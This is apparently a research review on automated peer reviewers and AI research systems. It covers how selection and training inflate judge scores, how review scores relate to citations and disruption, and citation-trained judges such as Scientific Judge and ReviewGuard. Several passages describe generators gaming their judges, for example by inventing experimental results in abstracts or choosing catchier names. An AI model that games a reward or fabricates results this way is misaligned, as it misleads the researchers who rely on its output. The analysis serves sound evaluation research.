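CycleReviewer rated CycleResearcher's best-of-100 papers 1.3 points above accepted human-written papers, while people rated them 1.6 points below. It overrated these papers by 2.2 points and The AI Scientist's by about 0.7, as one would expect if training and selection had increased b. The comparison is rough because three experts scored the machine-written papers, while the human baseline of 6.4 comes from ICLR's own reviewers and CycleReviewer's baseline of 5.69 covers accepted papers from several conferences.

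Most of the increase came from selection. Training on the reward raised the average score of a single draft by only 0.24 points, from 5.12 to 5.36, while keeping the best of 100 drafts added another 1.66. Training is riskier because it has no natural limit and affects every later paper, but a short training run can exploit a reviewer less than a long search does. Using a different judge, such as one trained to predict citations, would not remove the problem, because the writing model could learn that judge's biases too.

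### When an imperfect grader is still useful

A biased reviewer can still save a lot of work for a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better. In Weng and colleagues' study, CycleReviewer and the experts both rated CycleResearcher's papers above The AI Scientist's, even though CycleReviewer's scores were far too high.

The same applies to choosing among drafts. Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with human experts' judgement. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft will be about 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations better than average. About 78% of the system's drafts fall below that level. With the best of 100, the expected gain is 1.25 standard deviations. These are large improvements for a reviewer that gets many individual papers wrong, but the winning draft's score will, on average, overstate its quality.

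But the correlation is probably lower than 0.5 among one system's drafts, because figures of that size come from conference papers, which differ from one another much more than drafts on the same question do. With a correlation of 0.2, the best of ten would be only 0.31 standard deviations better than average.

Developers therefore need to measure the correlation on their own system's papers. People would have to grade a sample without seeing the automated scores, and the sample would have to include drafts that the automated reviewer rejected, which the Agents4Science sample did not. A sample of 50 papers would give only a rough estimate of the correlation but would be enough to expose an inflated average like Agent Laboratory's. Developers would have to repeat this after each round of training, because the writing model will have changed and may have learned new ways to raise its score.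 Grading some papers with another company's model would be cheaper, but it would miss any bias that the two models share.

For some research, developers can measure the result instead of grading the paper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a technique for training language models and measured how much it improved performance. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published. Persuasive writing cannot raise this score, but the score reflects only how well a technique works on the chosen test, and many papers make contributions that no such test measures.

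## Do reviewers' scores, human or machine, pick out significant work?

An automated reviewer that reproduced human experts' scores perfectly would be no better at finding significant research than those scores are. The scores depend partly on significance, but also on reviewing conventions and on who happened to review the paper.

### Matching scores without seeing significance

Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper's mean human score follows this formula:

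score = 0.6 × significance + 0.5 × convention + 0.62 × noise

"Convention" is how well the paper fits what reviewers usually reward, and "noise" is whatever depends on the particular reviewers. The three parts are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.38, or about 1, so each part's weight is also its correlation with the score. Significance and convention together make up 61% of the variance, consistent with the reliability of mean scores at NeurIPS and ICLR.

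The table compares three automated reviewers that see different parts of the score. The last column shows the average significance of the papers each reviewer would accept if it took the 30% it scored highest, in standard deviations above the average submission.

| What the reviewer sees | Correlation with human score | Correlation with significance | Average significance of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
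| Convention only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Significance only | 0.60 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Both, weighted as people weight them | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The convention-only reviewer chooses papers that are no more significant than a random selection. Yet its scores have a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, while one ICLR reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.445 with the mean of the paper's other reviewers, so it would count as better than human by that standard. Ranking the other two reviewers by agreement with people also puts them in the wrong order. The one that sees both parts agrees with people much better than the one that sees only significance, but it chooses less significant papers.

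In reality, significance and following convention probably correlate, because good researchers also tend to write complete papers. If the correlation were 0.3, the convention-only reviewer would match human scores even better, at 0.63, and would have some success at choosing significant papers. That success would disappear if authors or automated research systems learned to satisfy the conventions without doing better research.

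Agreement with human scores therefore can't show which of these reviewers a real model resembles. Finding out requires a measure of significance that doesn't come from the scores.

### What significance could mean

In one sense, a paper is significant if other researchers build on it. Researchers usually measure this with citations, and Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) note in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* that people usually assume citations reflect a work's impact. But researchers cite papers for different reasons. They may have used a paper's method, needed something to compare their own method with, or cited it because everyone in the field does. A mediocre paper on a popular topic can collect more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations leave out a paper's use in industry, its influence on public policy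 and its effect on what the public knows.

Significance can also mean disruption, which is how far a paper changes the direction of later research. An improvement to a standard method may be useful to thousands of people without being disruptive.

A third option is the considered judgement of an expert who knows the work well. Conference reviewers are supposed to provide something like this, but they read several papers in a few weeks, often outside their speciality. All three measures are proxies for significance, so a finding is more convincing if it holds for more than one.

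### Human scores and later citations

Seven years after chairing NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the 414 accepted papers and for 680 rejected papers, out of 1,264, that had appeared elsewhere or online. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared ICLR 2020 scores with citations per day since each paper went online. Huang and Zhou counted citations over 17 months for 126 papers from their ICLR 2025 sample. The table shows how strongly mean review scores correlated with citations.

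| Conference and study | All papers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence | not given | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020, Tran and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers in 2014 were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. But some of the contrast between the two groups would appear even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and correlations shrink when scores vary less. At that year's acceptance rate of about 25%, an overall correlation of 0.3 between scores and citations would become roughly 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted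 papers was lower still, at 0.05, so selection explains only part of the difference.

The 2014 reviewers did no better when asked about impact directly: their separate impact ratings correlated at only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations. If so, citations reflect presentation as well as substance, and a model could predict some of them without assessing the research.

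Tran and colleagues attribute most of their overall correlation of 0.46 to publicity. High-scoring papers get into the conference, and more people see and cite them. This is hard to prove because, as *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes, selective conferences could choose high-impact papers or could give papers more visibility and credibility, and nobody can accept papers at random to find out.

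The correlation among rejected papers partly tests Tran and colleagues' explanation, because none of those papers had the conference's publicity. Selection alone would have reduced the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.35 in that group, and they found 0.22. This fits their explanation, although the 0.35 estimate assumes that scores and citation ranks are roughly normally distributed. There was no correlation among the papers with the highest honours, but these included only 107 spotlights and 48 talks.

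Huang and Zhou's much higher correlation comes largely from the wide range of scores in their sample, which had a standard deviation of 2.16, compared with 1.16 for all ICLR 2025 submissions. With the usual spread and the same relationship between scores and citations, their correlation would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. They also needed a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, to find dated citations, and they left out uncited papers, so their 126 papers are mostly work that had already reached an audience. The separate correlations for accepted and rejected papers are based on 74 and 34 papers, and the data for the accepted group are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

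The source of the citation data matters too. Huang and Zhou first did this analysis with data from March 2026 and found a correlation of only 0.19. That source listed 57% of the papers as uncited. In the later data, with the same cutoff date, only 8% were uncited.

These results suggest that review scores somewhat predict later citations, mostly by separating weak papers from the rest. They are less useful for predicting which accepted papers will become influential, and even the better results may partly reflect publicity.

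### Disruption and the authors' own judgement

The usual measure of disruption is the CD index:

D = (n_f − n_b)/(n_f + n_b + n_k),

where n_f is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, n_b is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 30, 10 and 60, D is 20/100, or 0.2. A high value means that later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point.

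The index works badly when the citation network is sparse. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, therefore mainly uses a newer measure. An algorithm follows chains of citations through the network and gives each paper a vector p for the work before it and a vector f for the work after it. Its disruption is

Δ = 1 − (f · p)/(|f||p|),

which is high when the two vectors point in different directions.

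Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, the correlation between mean review score and disruption was −0.003. With so many papers, a correlation of 0.05 would have been easy to detect. Accepted and rejected papers also had almost the same average disruption, although this comparison leaves out the many rejected papers that never entered the citation record.

The measure captures something about influence, since it picks out the 2% of papers that other ICLR papers cite most, with an AUC of 0.83. But it misses important work that continues an existing line of research. Score-Based SDE, which won an ICLR best-paper award, is only at the 26th percentile because the research that followed it stayed close to the research before it. Huang's network also contains only citations between ICLR papers. The result is therefore good evidence that reviewers do not reward changes of direction,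 but weak evidence that they miss other kinds of importance. Huang interprets the result to mean that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit.

For each topic, Huang also compared papers' scores with their later disruption. Relative to that disruption, papers on text-to-video generation and vision transformers received the most generous scores, and papers on quantum machine learning and active learning received the harshest. Huang concludes that reviewers favour fashionable subfields. This preference would be a convention in the sense of the invented example, and a model that learned it would match human scores better.

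Authors may know more about their papers' prospects than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them immediately after the deadline. They then counted citations over 16 months and compared each author's first- and last-ranked papers, as well as the author's papers with the highest and lowest review scores.

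| Average citations | First-ranked by author | Last-ranked by author | Highest review score | Lowest review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, the whole advantage could come from one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it below the others. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper moves a group's average by about 3.5 citations. The result for rejected papers is more convincing because it doesn't depend on such an extreme case.

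Authors can also help their favourite papers by promoting them or continuing the work. Su and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for self-citations and for when preprints appeared, but those adjustments can't remove every advantage. Still, the authors ranked their papers before any reviews existed. If their rankings predicted success even partly because they knew the work, then some information about a paper's future was available at submission and the scores didn't capture it. An automated reviewer that matched the scores perfectly could therefore lack that information too.

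### What model scores add

Models' scores also correlate with citations, but less strongly than human scores did in Huang and Zhou's test. The correlation was 0.57 for human scores, 0.38 for group rating (in which GPT-4o-mini scored five papers at a time), 0.31 for Elo and 0.24 for direct rating.

These numbers don't show whether a model noticed anything that reviewers had missed. A model that only imitated reviewers would correlate with citations too, because human scores do. A partial correlation measures what remains after holding the human score fixed. If x is the model's score, y is citations and z is the human score, then

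r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

On these papers, Elo correlated at 0.353 with human scores, so its partial correlation with citations is

(0.308 − 0.353 × 0.568) / √((1 − 0.353²)(1 − 0.568²)) = 0.1075/0.770 = 0.140.

With only 126 papers, this is not significantly different from zero, so most of Elo's ability to predict citations could come from its agreement with reviewers' scores. Direct rating fell further, to 0.09.

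Group rating's agreement with reviewers was 0.242, lower than Elo's, but it kept a partial correlation of 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46). That result remained significant after Huang and Zhou corrected for running 18 tests.

A positive partial correlation can be misleading because human scores contain noise. Controlling for a paper's noisy score doesn't fully control for the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. In the invented example, the reviewer that sees both significance and convention would have a partial correlation of 0.6 with significance, although it has no information that human reviewers collectively lack. Noise can't explain much of group rating's result, however. Scores in Huang and Zhou's sample were spread so widely that their reliability was about 0.90, and correcting for the noise lowers that result only from 0.304 to about 0.29.

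Other explanations are harder to rule out. The figure for group rating averages three runs, while Elo and direct rating had one run each, so group rating had less random variation. GPT-4o-mini also read only titles and abstracts, which reveal a paper's topic, and papers on popular topics attract more citations whatever their quality. Seeing five abstracts together might make it easier to tell which topics are popular. Huang and Zhou present the result as something to test further, which seems right for one small model and one conference.

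Among accepted papers, group rating was also the only procedure whose scores correlated significantly with citations (0.33, compared with 0.10 for Elo and 0.08 for direct rating). This fits the finding by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez that newer models did not rate conference talks above posters. In both cases, models could help separate weak papers from acceptable ones but could not reliably rank the acceptable ones.

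A larger test had a better result for models. Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions, checked how often other researchers cited the papers that each method chose:

| Method of choosing papers | Average citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, comparing pairs | 20.0 |
| Human reviewers and area chairs | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rating papers separately | 11.4 |
| Random choice | 8.6 |

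The model chose only 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted, so it matched the human citation average with a largely different set. Many of its choices lacked the publicity that acceptance brings, which makes the result more impressive, but a few heavily cited papers can dominate an average.

The papers the model chose also suggest how it may have reached that figure. They were more similar in topic to other submissions and came more often from a few prestigious institutions. Mainstream work from well-known groups tends to attract citations, and a model could favour it without judging the contribution. The model also accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32% for human reviewers, but only 12% of learning theory papers, compared with 50%. The average was still 19.0 when Zhang and colleagues made the model accept the same share of each field as the conference had, so the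 choice of fields was not essential to the result.

### Finding the most cited papers

Average citations are a poor guide to the rare papers that transform a field. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open models review papers from OpenReview and tested whether the scores picked out "hit papers", the 1% most cited in their field. Scores from the best model, gpt-oss-120b, separated hits from other papers with an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.573 for human scores and 0.526 for another model, Qwen3-Next. The gpt-oss-120b scores also had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores.

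Akella and colleagues chose the papers in a way that made the comparison unfair to people. They combined hits that reviewers had rated highly, hits that reviewers had missed, and ordinary papers that reviewers had overrated. They don't mention including any ordinary papers that reviewers had correctly rated low. Two of the three groups consist of human mistakes, which lowers the human AUC, while the model's mistakes didn't affect the selection.

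gpt-oss-120b may also have had an advantage from its training data. A paper must be at least five years old to have a five-year citation count, so the training data could have included both the paper and later work that praised it. A slightly higher AUC under these conditions is little evidence that the model can recognise which new papers will be highly cited. The models also showed no particular ability to identify disruptive work. Human scores and gpt-oss-120b's scores both tended to be lower for papers with a higher disruption index, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.21 respectively.

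Asking a model directly about disruption potential didn't help either. Huang had GPT-4o-mini rate all 36,113 papers for it from 0 to 10, using titles and abstracts. The ratings identified the 2% of papers most cited by other ICLR papers with an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. Most best-paper winners received a 7. This is a harsh test because the prompt told the model not to judge by likely citations, but the ratings also had almost no correlation with the citation-based measure's main strength, finding influential papers.

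All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may judge significance much better. This is hard to test because citations take time to accumulate. By the time a paper has enough citations for a useful test, the newest models' training data may include the paper and information about its reception, while models trained before its publication are out of date.

### Do reviewers' preferences stay the same?

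The weight on convention, 0.5 in the invented example, may change over time. If reviewers start to reward different things, a model trained on old reviews could apply conventions that people have since abandoned.

A change is hard to detect from human scores alone. Suppose papers with elaborate vocabulary scored well in 2018 but not in 2025. Reviewers may have stopped rewarding the vocabulary, or weaker papers may have started using it. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, separates these explanations with a "frozen rater", a model that had reviewed ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025 within a few months in early 2025, always with the same prompt. Its standards could not have changed between the older and newer papers. In simplified form,

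change in human weight = effect of different papers + change in reviewers' preferences,

change in machine weight = effect of different papers.

Subtracting the second from the first isolates the change in preferences only if changes in the papers affect people and the model in similar ways, which the design does not guarantee.

Zheng applied the method to 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions. The main feature was the complexity of the abstract, measured by its use of long words outside the technical vocabulary of machine learning. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a paper scored when its abstract was one standard deviation more complex, with the abstract's technical vocabulary, length and variation in sentence length held fixed.

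| Year | Human reviewers | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| 2019 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| 2020 | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| 2021 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2022 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| 2023 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| 2024 | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | 0.082 |

Human reviewers' preference for complex words disappeared, while the model's stayed about the same. The figures for single years are noisy, but the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 lists of random words, and none showed a comparable decline. Human reviewers still responded to style, as they continued to reward varied sentence lengths, which had no clear effect on the model's scores.

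Zheng suggests that reviewers discounted elaborate prose because language models had made it easy to produce. But the weight human reviewers gave to such prose was already close to zero in the 2023 data, for which reviews were due before ChatGPT came out, and it was just as low in 2020. This timing weakens the explanation, so the study is better evidence that preferences changed than of why they changed.

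The effect was small even at the start. In 2018 to 2020, papers with abstracts more complex than 90% of the others got human scores only 0.075 standard deviations higher than papers with typical abstracts. Papers with complex vocabulary may also have contained better research in those years. Unlike the rewriting tests described earlier, an analysis of ordinary papers can't rule this out.

The human and machine scores correlated at 0.245 overall. Zheng considers this close to the usual agreement between human reviewers, although the same features of the text affected the two sets of scores differently. Zheng also predicts that models trained on older reviews will reward complex words more than current reviewers do, but has not yet tested this by training models on reviews from different years.

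## What does a model learn when it is trained on citations instead of review scores?

Citations are an alternative training target to review scores. They come from the many researchers who later use or at least mention a paper, rather than from its three or four reviewers. If a model trained only on citations can also predict review scores, the two targets must have something in common.

### Learning to pick the more-cited paper

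Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge to say which of two papers has more citations. Training went through these steps:

1. The researchers collected citation counts for 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024.
2. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
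3. The model read the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. It did this eight times for each pair.
4. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it named the more-cited paper and 0 if it did not. Training then made the rewarded answers more likely.

The last step uses a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others for the same pair:

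advantage = (reward − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

The main test had 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half of the larger count. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0. The most accurate version of the judge, with 30 billion parameters, had these results:

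| Which paper has more of this? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review score at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. Its 1.1-point difference from the trained model on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers (87.5%, compared with the trained model's 83.5%). The training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger one, which seems to have had most of this ability already.

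A model can do well on older papers by remembering how often they were cited. In one published example, the judge chose Open3D, a software library, and recalled that it had over 10,000 citations. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) notes that leading models disproportionately recall already highly cited work. The 2025 papers are a better test, especially the 194 pairs published between September and December, after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from. On those pairs, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge does not depend on memory of the papers. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when these papers were only seven to eleven months old, so they measure early attention, whereas Tong and colleagues define scientific taste by long-term impact.

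### From citations to review scores

The ICLR result is the most relevant to automated reviewers, because the judge's training used no review scores. But 88.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two papers in each test pair had a median score difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Tong and colleagues took papers from 2017 to 2026, removed those whose reviewers had been less confident or had disagreed more, and kept only papers in the top or bottom 10% of each year's scores.

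A weak judge can do well on such pairs. Suppose its private score for a paper correlates at r with the human score, and both are roughly normally distributed. If two papers' human scores are d standard deviations apart, the judge prefers the higher-scored one with probability

Φ(r·d/√(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Human means at ICLR 2025 had a standard deviation of 1.16, so a gap of 6.1 points is about 5.3 standard deviations. A correlation of only 0.31 would then be enough for 89% accuracy. On randomly chosen pairs, the same judge would be right about 60% of the time. The estimate is rough, because the spread of scores differs between years and the test required consistent answers, but the result is compatible with quite modest agreement on ordinary submissions.

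Some of the gain from training may also come from better consistency. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 1.6% on the ICLR pairs before training, far below random guessing, so it must usually have chosen the same position whichever paper was there. After training it scored 73.7%. The 30-billion-parameter model started with much less of this problem, but better consistency could still explain part of its gain of almost 12 points.

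The transfer shows that citations and review scores share a component. It could be significance, since important papers may both impress reviewers and attract citations. It could be the popularity of the topic, if reviewers favour fashionable subfields as Huang's study of disruption suggests. It could also be presentation, because the judge reads abstracts instead of whole papers. Review scores may also partly cause citations, because acceptance brings publicity, but this probably explains little of the transfer, since most of the training pairs came from physics.

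There is some evidence that the judge learned to predict popularity. It also became better at predicting online attention, which Tong and colleagues say does not measure scientific quality. Its written reasoning often mentions fame. When it compared Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper about extracting structured information from text, it gave the Gemini report's "brand power" as one reason for its choice. Such explanations don't always reveal what caused a model's answer, but the judge had information about fame, and using it could help predict citations.

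The judge may also have relied on prior knowledge of ICLR. In the published ICLR example, its reasoning starts with which paper the conference would be more likely to accept. It then chooses a theoretical paper on graph neural networks, rated 10, over one on a sentiment dictionary for Amharic, rated 0, on the grounds that ICLR values theory and general principles of deep learning. This reasoning reflects good knowledge of the conference's preferences, which would help even a judge that could not recognise significance.

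Tong and colleagues used two sets of controlled citation pairs to test whether the judge had learned only to prefer famous research groups or broad popular topics. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the same quarter of the year. In another 245, the titles and abstracts were similar according to a text-embedding model. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in both sets, for two sizes of model, so the judge had learned more than those preferences.

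But one paper by a professor can be more fashionable than another, and a median embedding similarity of 0.75 (where 1 is identical) still allows one paper in a pair to be about a more popular method. Neither control holds wording fixed. Rewriting the abstracts without changing their claims, as in the style tests described earlier, would show how much of the judge's preference depends on presentation. It would also help to test the judge on papers with high review scores and few citations, and on papers with low scores and many citations, because what the two measures have in common cannot explain success on those papers.

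### Ideas trained to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter judge to compute rewards for an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposed eight follow-up papers, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs of proposals, and each proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

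The trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases, by majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A generator trained with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as judge, which had no citation training, won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model, with or without citation training. Citation training added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the starting papers came from later in the year.

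No person judged these ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ran the experiments, yet the abstracts include results. One winning abstract describes its proposed method as recovering more correct answers than standard training, although the method exists only in that abstract. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the idea partly because it was "better-branded". A generator can raise its reward by inventing better results or choosing a catchier name, which was also a weakness of CycleResearcher, whose reward came from simulated review scores.

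In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that the two papers in each of the judge's training pairs pursue different goals, which lets the judge rely on phrasing and topic popularity. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then trained a reward model to predict which of five levels of citations per year a paper fell into. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

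Leaving out the results is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the effect of topic popularity on the reward model's scores. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the model could learn which goals attract citations. Popularity matters less when the reward model is used to train an idea generator, because the ideas being compared then have the same goal.

Again, only models evaluated that generator, and they disagreed greatly about how good its ideas were. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of them impactful compared with the original paper's idea, while GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% impactful. Both still rated the trained generator higher than its untrained version, which scored 52.6% with GPT-4.1 and 3.5% with GPT-5.1. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may be biased.

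### A reviewer trained on reviews, then citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, combined the two targets. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, to write reviews like those on OpenReview. Then they used GRPO to move its ratings towards citation counts, with four reviews of each paper and 5,567 accepted papers. For a rating r and a citation count c, the reward is

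R = 10 − 1.8·|r − min(10, c/5)| + 4·B,

where B is 1 if the paper has more than 150 citations and a rating of at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A paper with 20 citations has a target rating of 20/5 = 4. Rating it 7 therefore earns 10 − 1.8 × 3 = 4.6. For a paper with 200 citations, the target stops at 10, so a rating of 7 earns 10 − 1.8 × 3 + 4 = 8.6. A rating of 6 would earn only 2.8, which gives the model a strong reason to reach 7.

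The main result concerns papers that a conference rejected and another venue later published. Rasool and colleagues report a rank correlation with citations of 0.776 for ReviewGuard, 0.681 for the model before citation training and 0.492 for human reviewers. They calculated these figures on the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 such papers, divided into ten groups of 100 by citation count. Five of the groups are shown here:

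| Group | Average citations | Average human score | Average ReviewGuard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | 214.0 | 5.32 | 6.48 |
| Third | 27.5 | 5.10 | 6.39 |
| Fifth | 15.0 | 5.25 | 6.08 |
| Eighth | 8.0 | 5.18 | 5.79 |
| Least cited | 5.8 | 5.06 | 5.37 |

These averages do not fit the reported correlations. If human scores correlated at 0.49 with citation rank across 1,000 papers, the most-cited group's average should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the least-cited group's. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, that gap would be 1.2 points, but the actual gap is 0.26. The trend across all ten groups implies a human correlation of about 0.06. ReviewGuard's scores do rise with citations, but its reported correlation of 0.776 would require the scores of all 1,000 papers to have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Its published scores for individual papers range from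 4.9 to 7.7, which suggests a wider spread and a lower correlation.

Calculating the correlations on the group averages would give about 0.31 for the human reviewers and 0.99 for ReviewGuard, so that doesn't explain 0.776 and 0.492 either. It is unclear how those two figures were produced, and neither should count as an established result.

The choice of papers would make the comparison difficult even if the numbers agreed. Every paper in the sample had been rejected, mostly because of low human scores, which narrows the range of the human scores but not of the model's. Choosing papers by their later citations also excludes most papers that had little influence. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation falls to 0.612, and there is no human figure to compare it with. On the most-cited accepted papers, its correlation is 0.427, compared with 0.18 for people, but the citation stage of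 its training also used accepted papers.

Rasool and colleagues also report that ReviewGuard "rescued" 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers by rating them at least 7, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. But ReviewGuard scored the 1,000 papers almost a point higher on average than human reviewers did, so the fixed threshold favours it. A fair test would let both flag the same number of papers.

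Hindsight is another problem. ReviewGuard rated MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, at 7.7, while the human average was 5.25. Its review praises MMBench for having already become a standard benchmark, which no reviewer could have learned from the submission. The claim may come from training data that reflected the benchmark's success, or the model may have learned to make such claims about papers it rates highly.

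The best evidence that the citation stage helps is a smaller comparison on validation papers. Fine-tuning on reviews alone gave a correlation of 0.279 with citations, and adding the citation reward raised it to 0.461. The improvement is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model can identify important new work that reviewers have missed.

### Are citations a better target?

The most obvious objection to citations is that they reward fashionable topics. One of Scientific Judge's test pairs compared a paper that introduced a new benchmark and method for a specialised problem with an overview of YOLOv11, an existing object-detection model. The 30-billion-parameter judge chose the first paper, partly because its contribution was new, but the test counted this as a mistake because the overview had more citations. A judge trained on many such pairs will learn to favour famous names over new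 contributions.

Field size has a similar effect, since more researchers could cite a paper in a large field. Tong and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing papers within a subfield, but ReviewGuard's reward does not adjust for field size.

Matching papers by date gives them the same time to collect citations, but does not correct for delayed recognition. If the more important of two papers takes ten years to become widely cited, the judge learns the wrong answer for that pair. Waiting longer before counting citations would correct some labels, but the judge would then be trained on older research. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

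Acceptance makes a paper more visible, so reviewers' opinions still partly influence a model trained on citations. Comparing only papers with the same conference decision would remove much of this effect. The controls for author and topic don't, because one of two similar papers may have appeared at a better-known conference.

Defenders of citations can reply that these faults must be weighed against those of review scores. Citations combine the choices of many researchers who have had time to try a method, and a paper that all its reviewers underrated can still be widely cited. Tong and colleagues compare citations to David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The comparison only partly holds, because a researcher who cites a paper for background has not judged it. Citations are still a useful second target because their errors differ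 from those of review scores, so a model that does well on both is less likely to have learned only the faults of one.

Other measures from the citation record solve only some of these problems. *MIRAI* (2026) predicts PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. This reduces the influence of citations from obscure papers but can favour established topics. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, combine seven measures into one score. A critic of citations would want to avoid much of what goes into it, including citations themselves (29.5%), the journal's prestige (15.3%), and the number of authors and countries (10.1%). They set the weights by how well each measure predicted citations or journal prestige for 998 quantum physics papers, then applied them to six disciplines.

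Language models may also make citations less informative. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose which real papers to cite without information about the papers' status. Models from different companies tended to favour the same papers, and the preference depended on titles and abstracts. The study did not detect this shared preference in experts who chose from the same papers. It covered a single topic and did not test whether such choices affect citations in published work. But if models choose many of the references in future papers, a judge trained on citations will partly learn the preferences of other models.

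### Experimental results as a target

Replicating a paper or asking experts to judge it years later could avoid some of these problems, but either takes far more work than looking up its citation count. Experimental results are easier to collect in machine learning, where public leaderboards record how well methods perform on the same task.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from such leaderboards. They removed results and method names from the descriptions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which idea had scored higher. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The model was also robust to paraphrasing of the descriptions and passed tests for a preference for longer or newer ideas.

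Persuasive writing cannot change a leaderboard result, just as it could not change the result in Owen and Bye's test of AI agents, but many important papers have no such result to measure. The leaderboards also list published methods, so they leave out most of the ideas that failed.

Records from research in progress can include those failures. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of more than 2,600 recorded experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. This sometimes helped more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. A reviewer who sees only a finished paper has little information about what was tried before.

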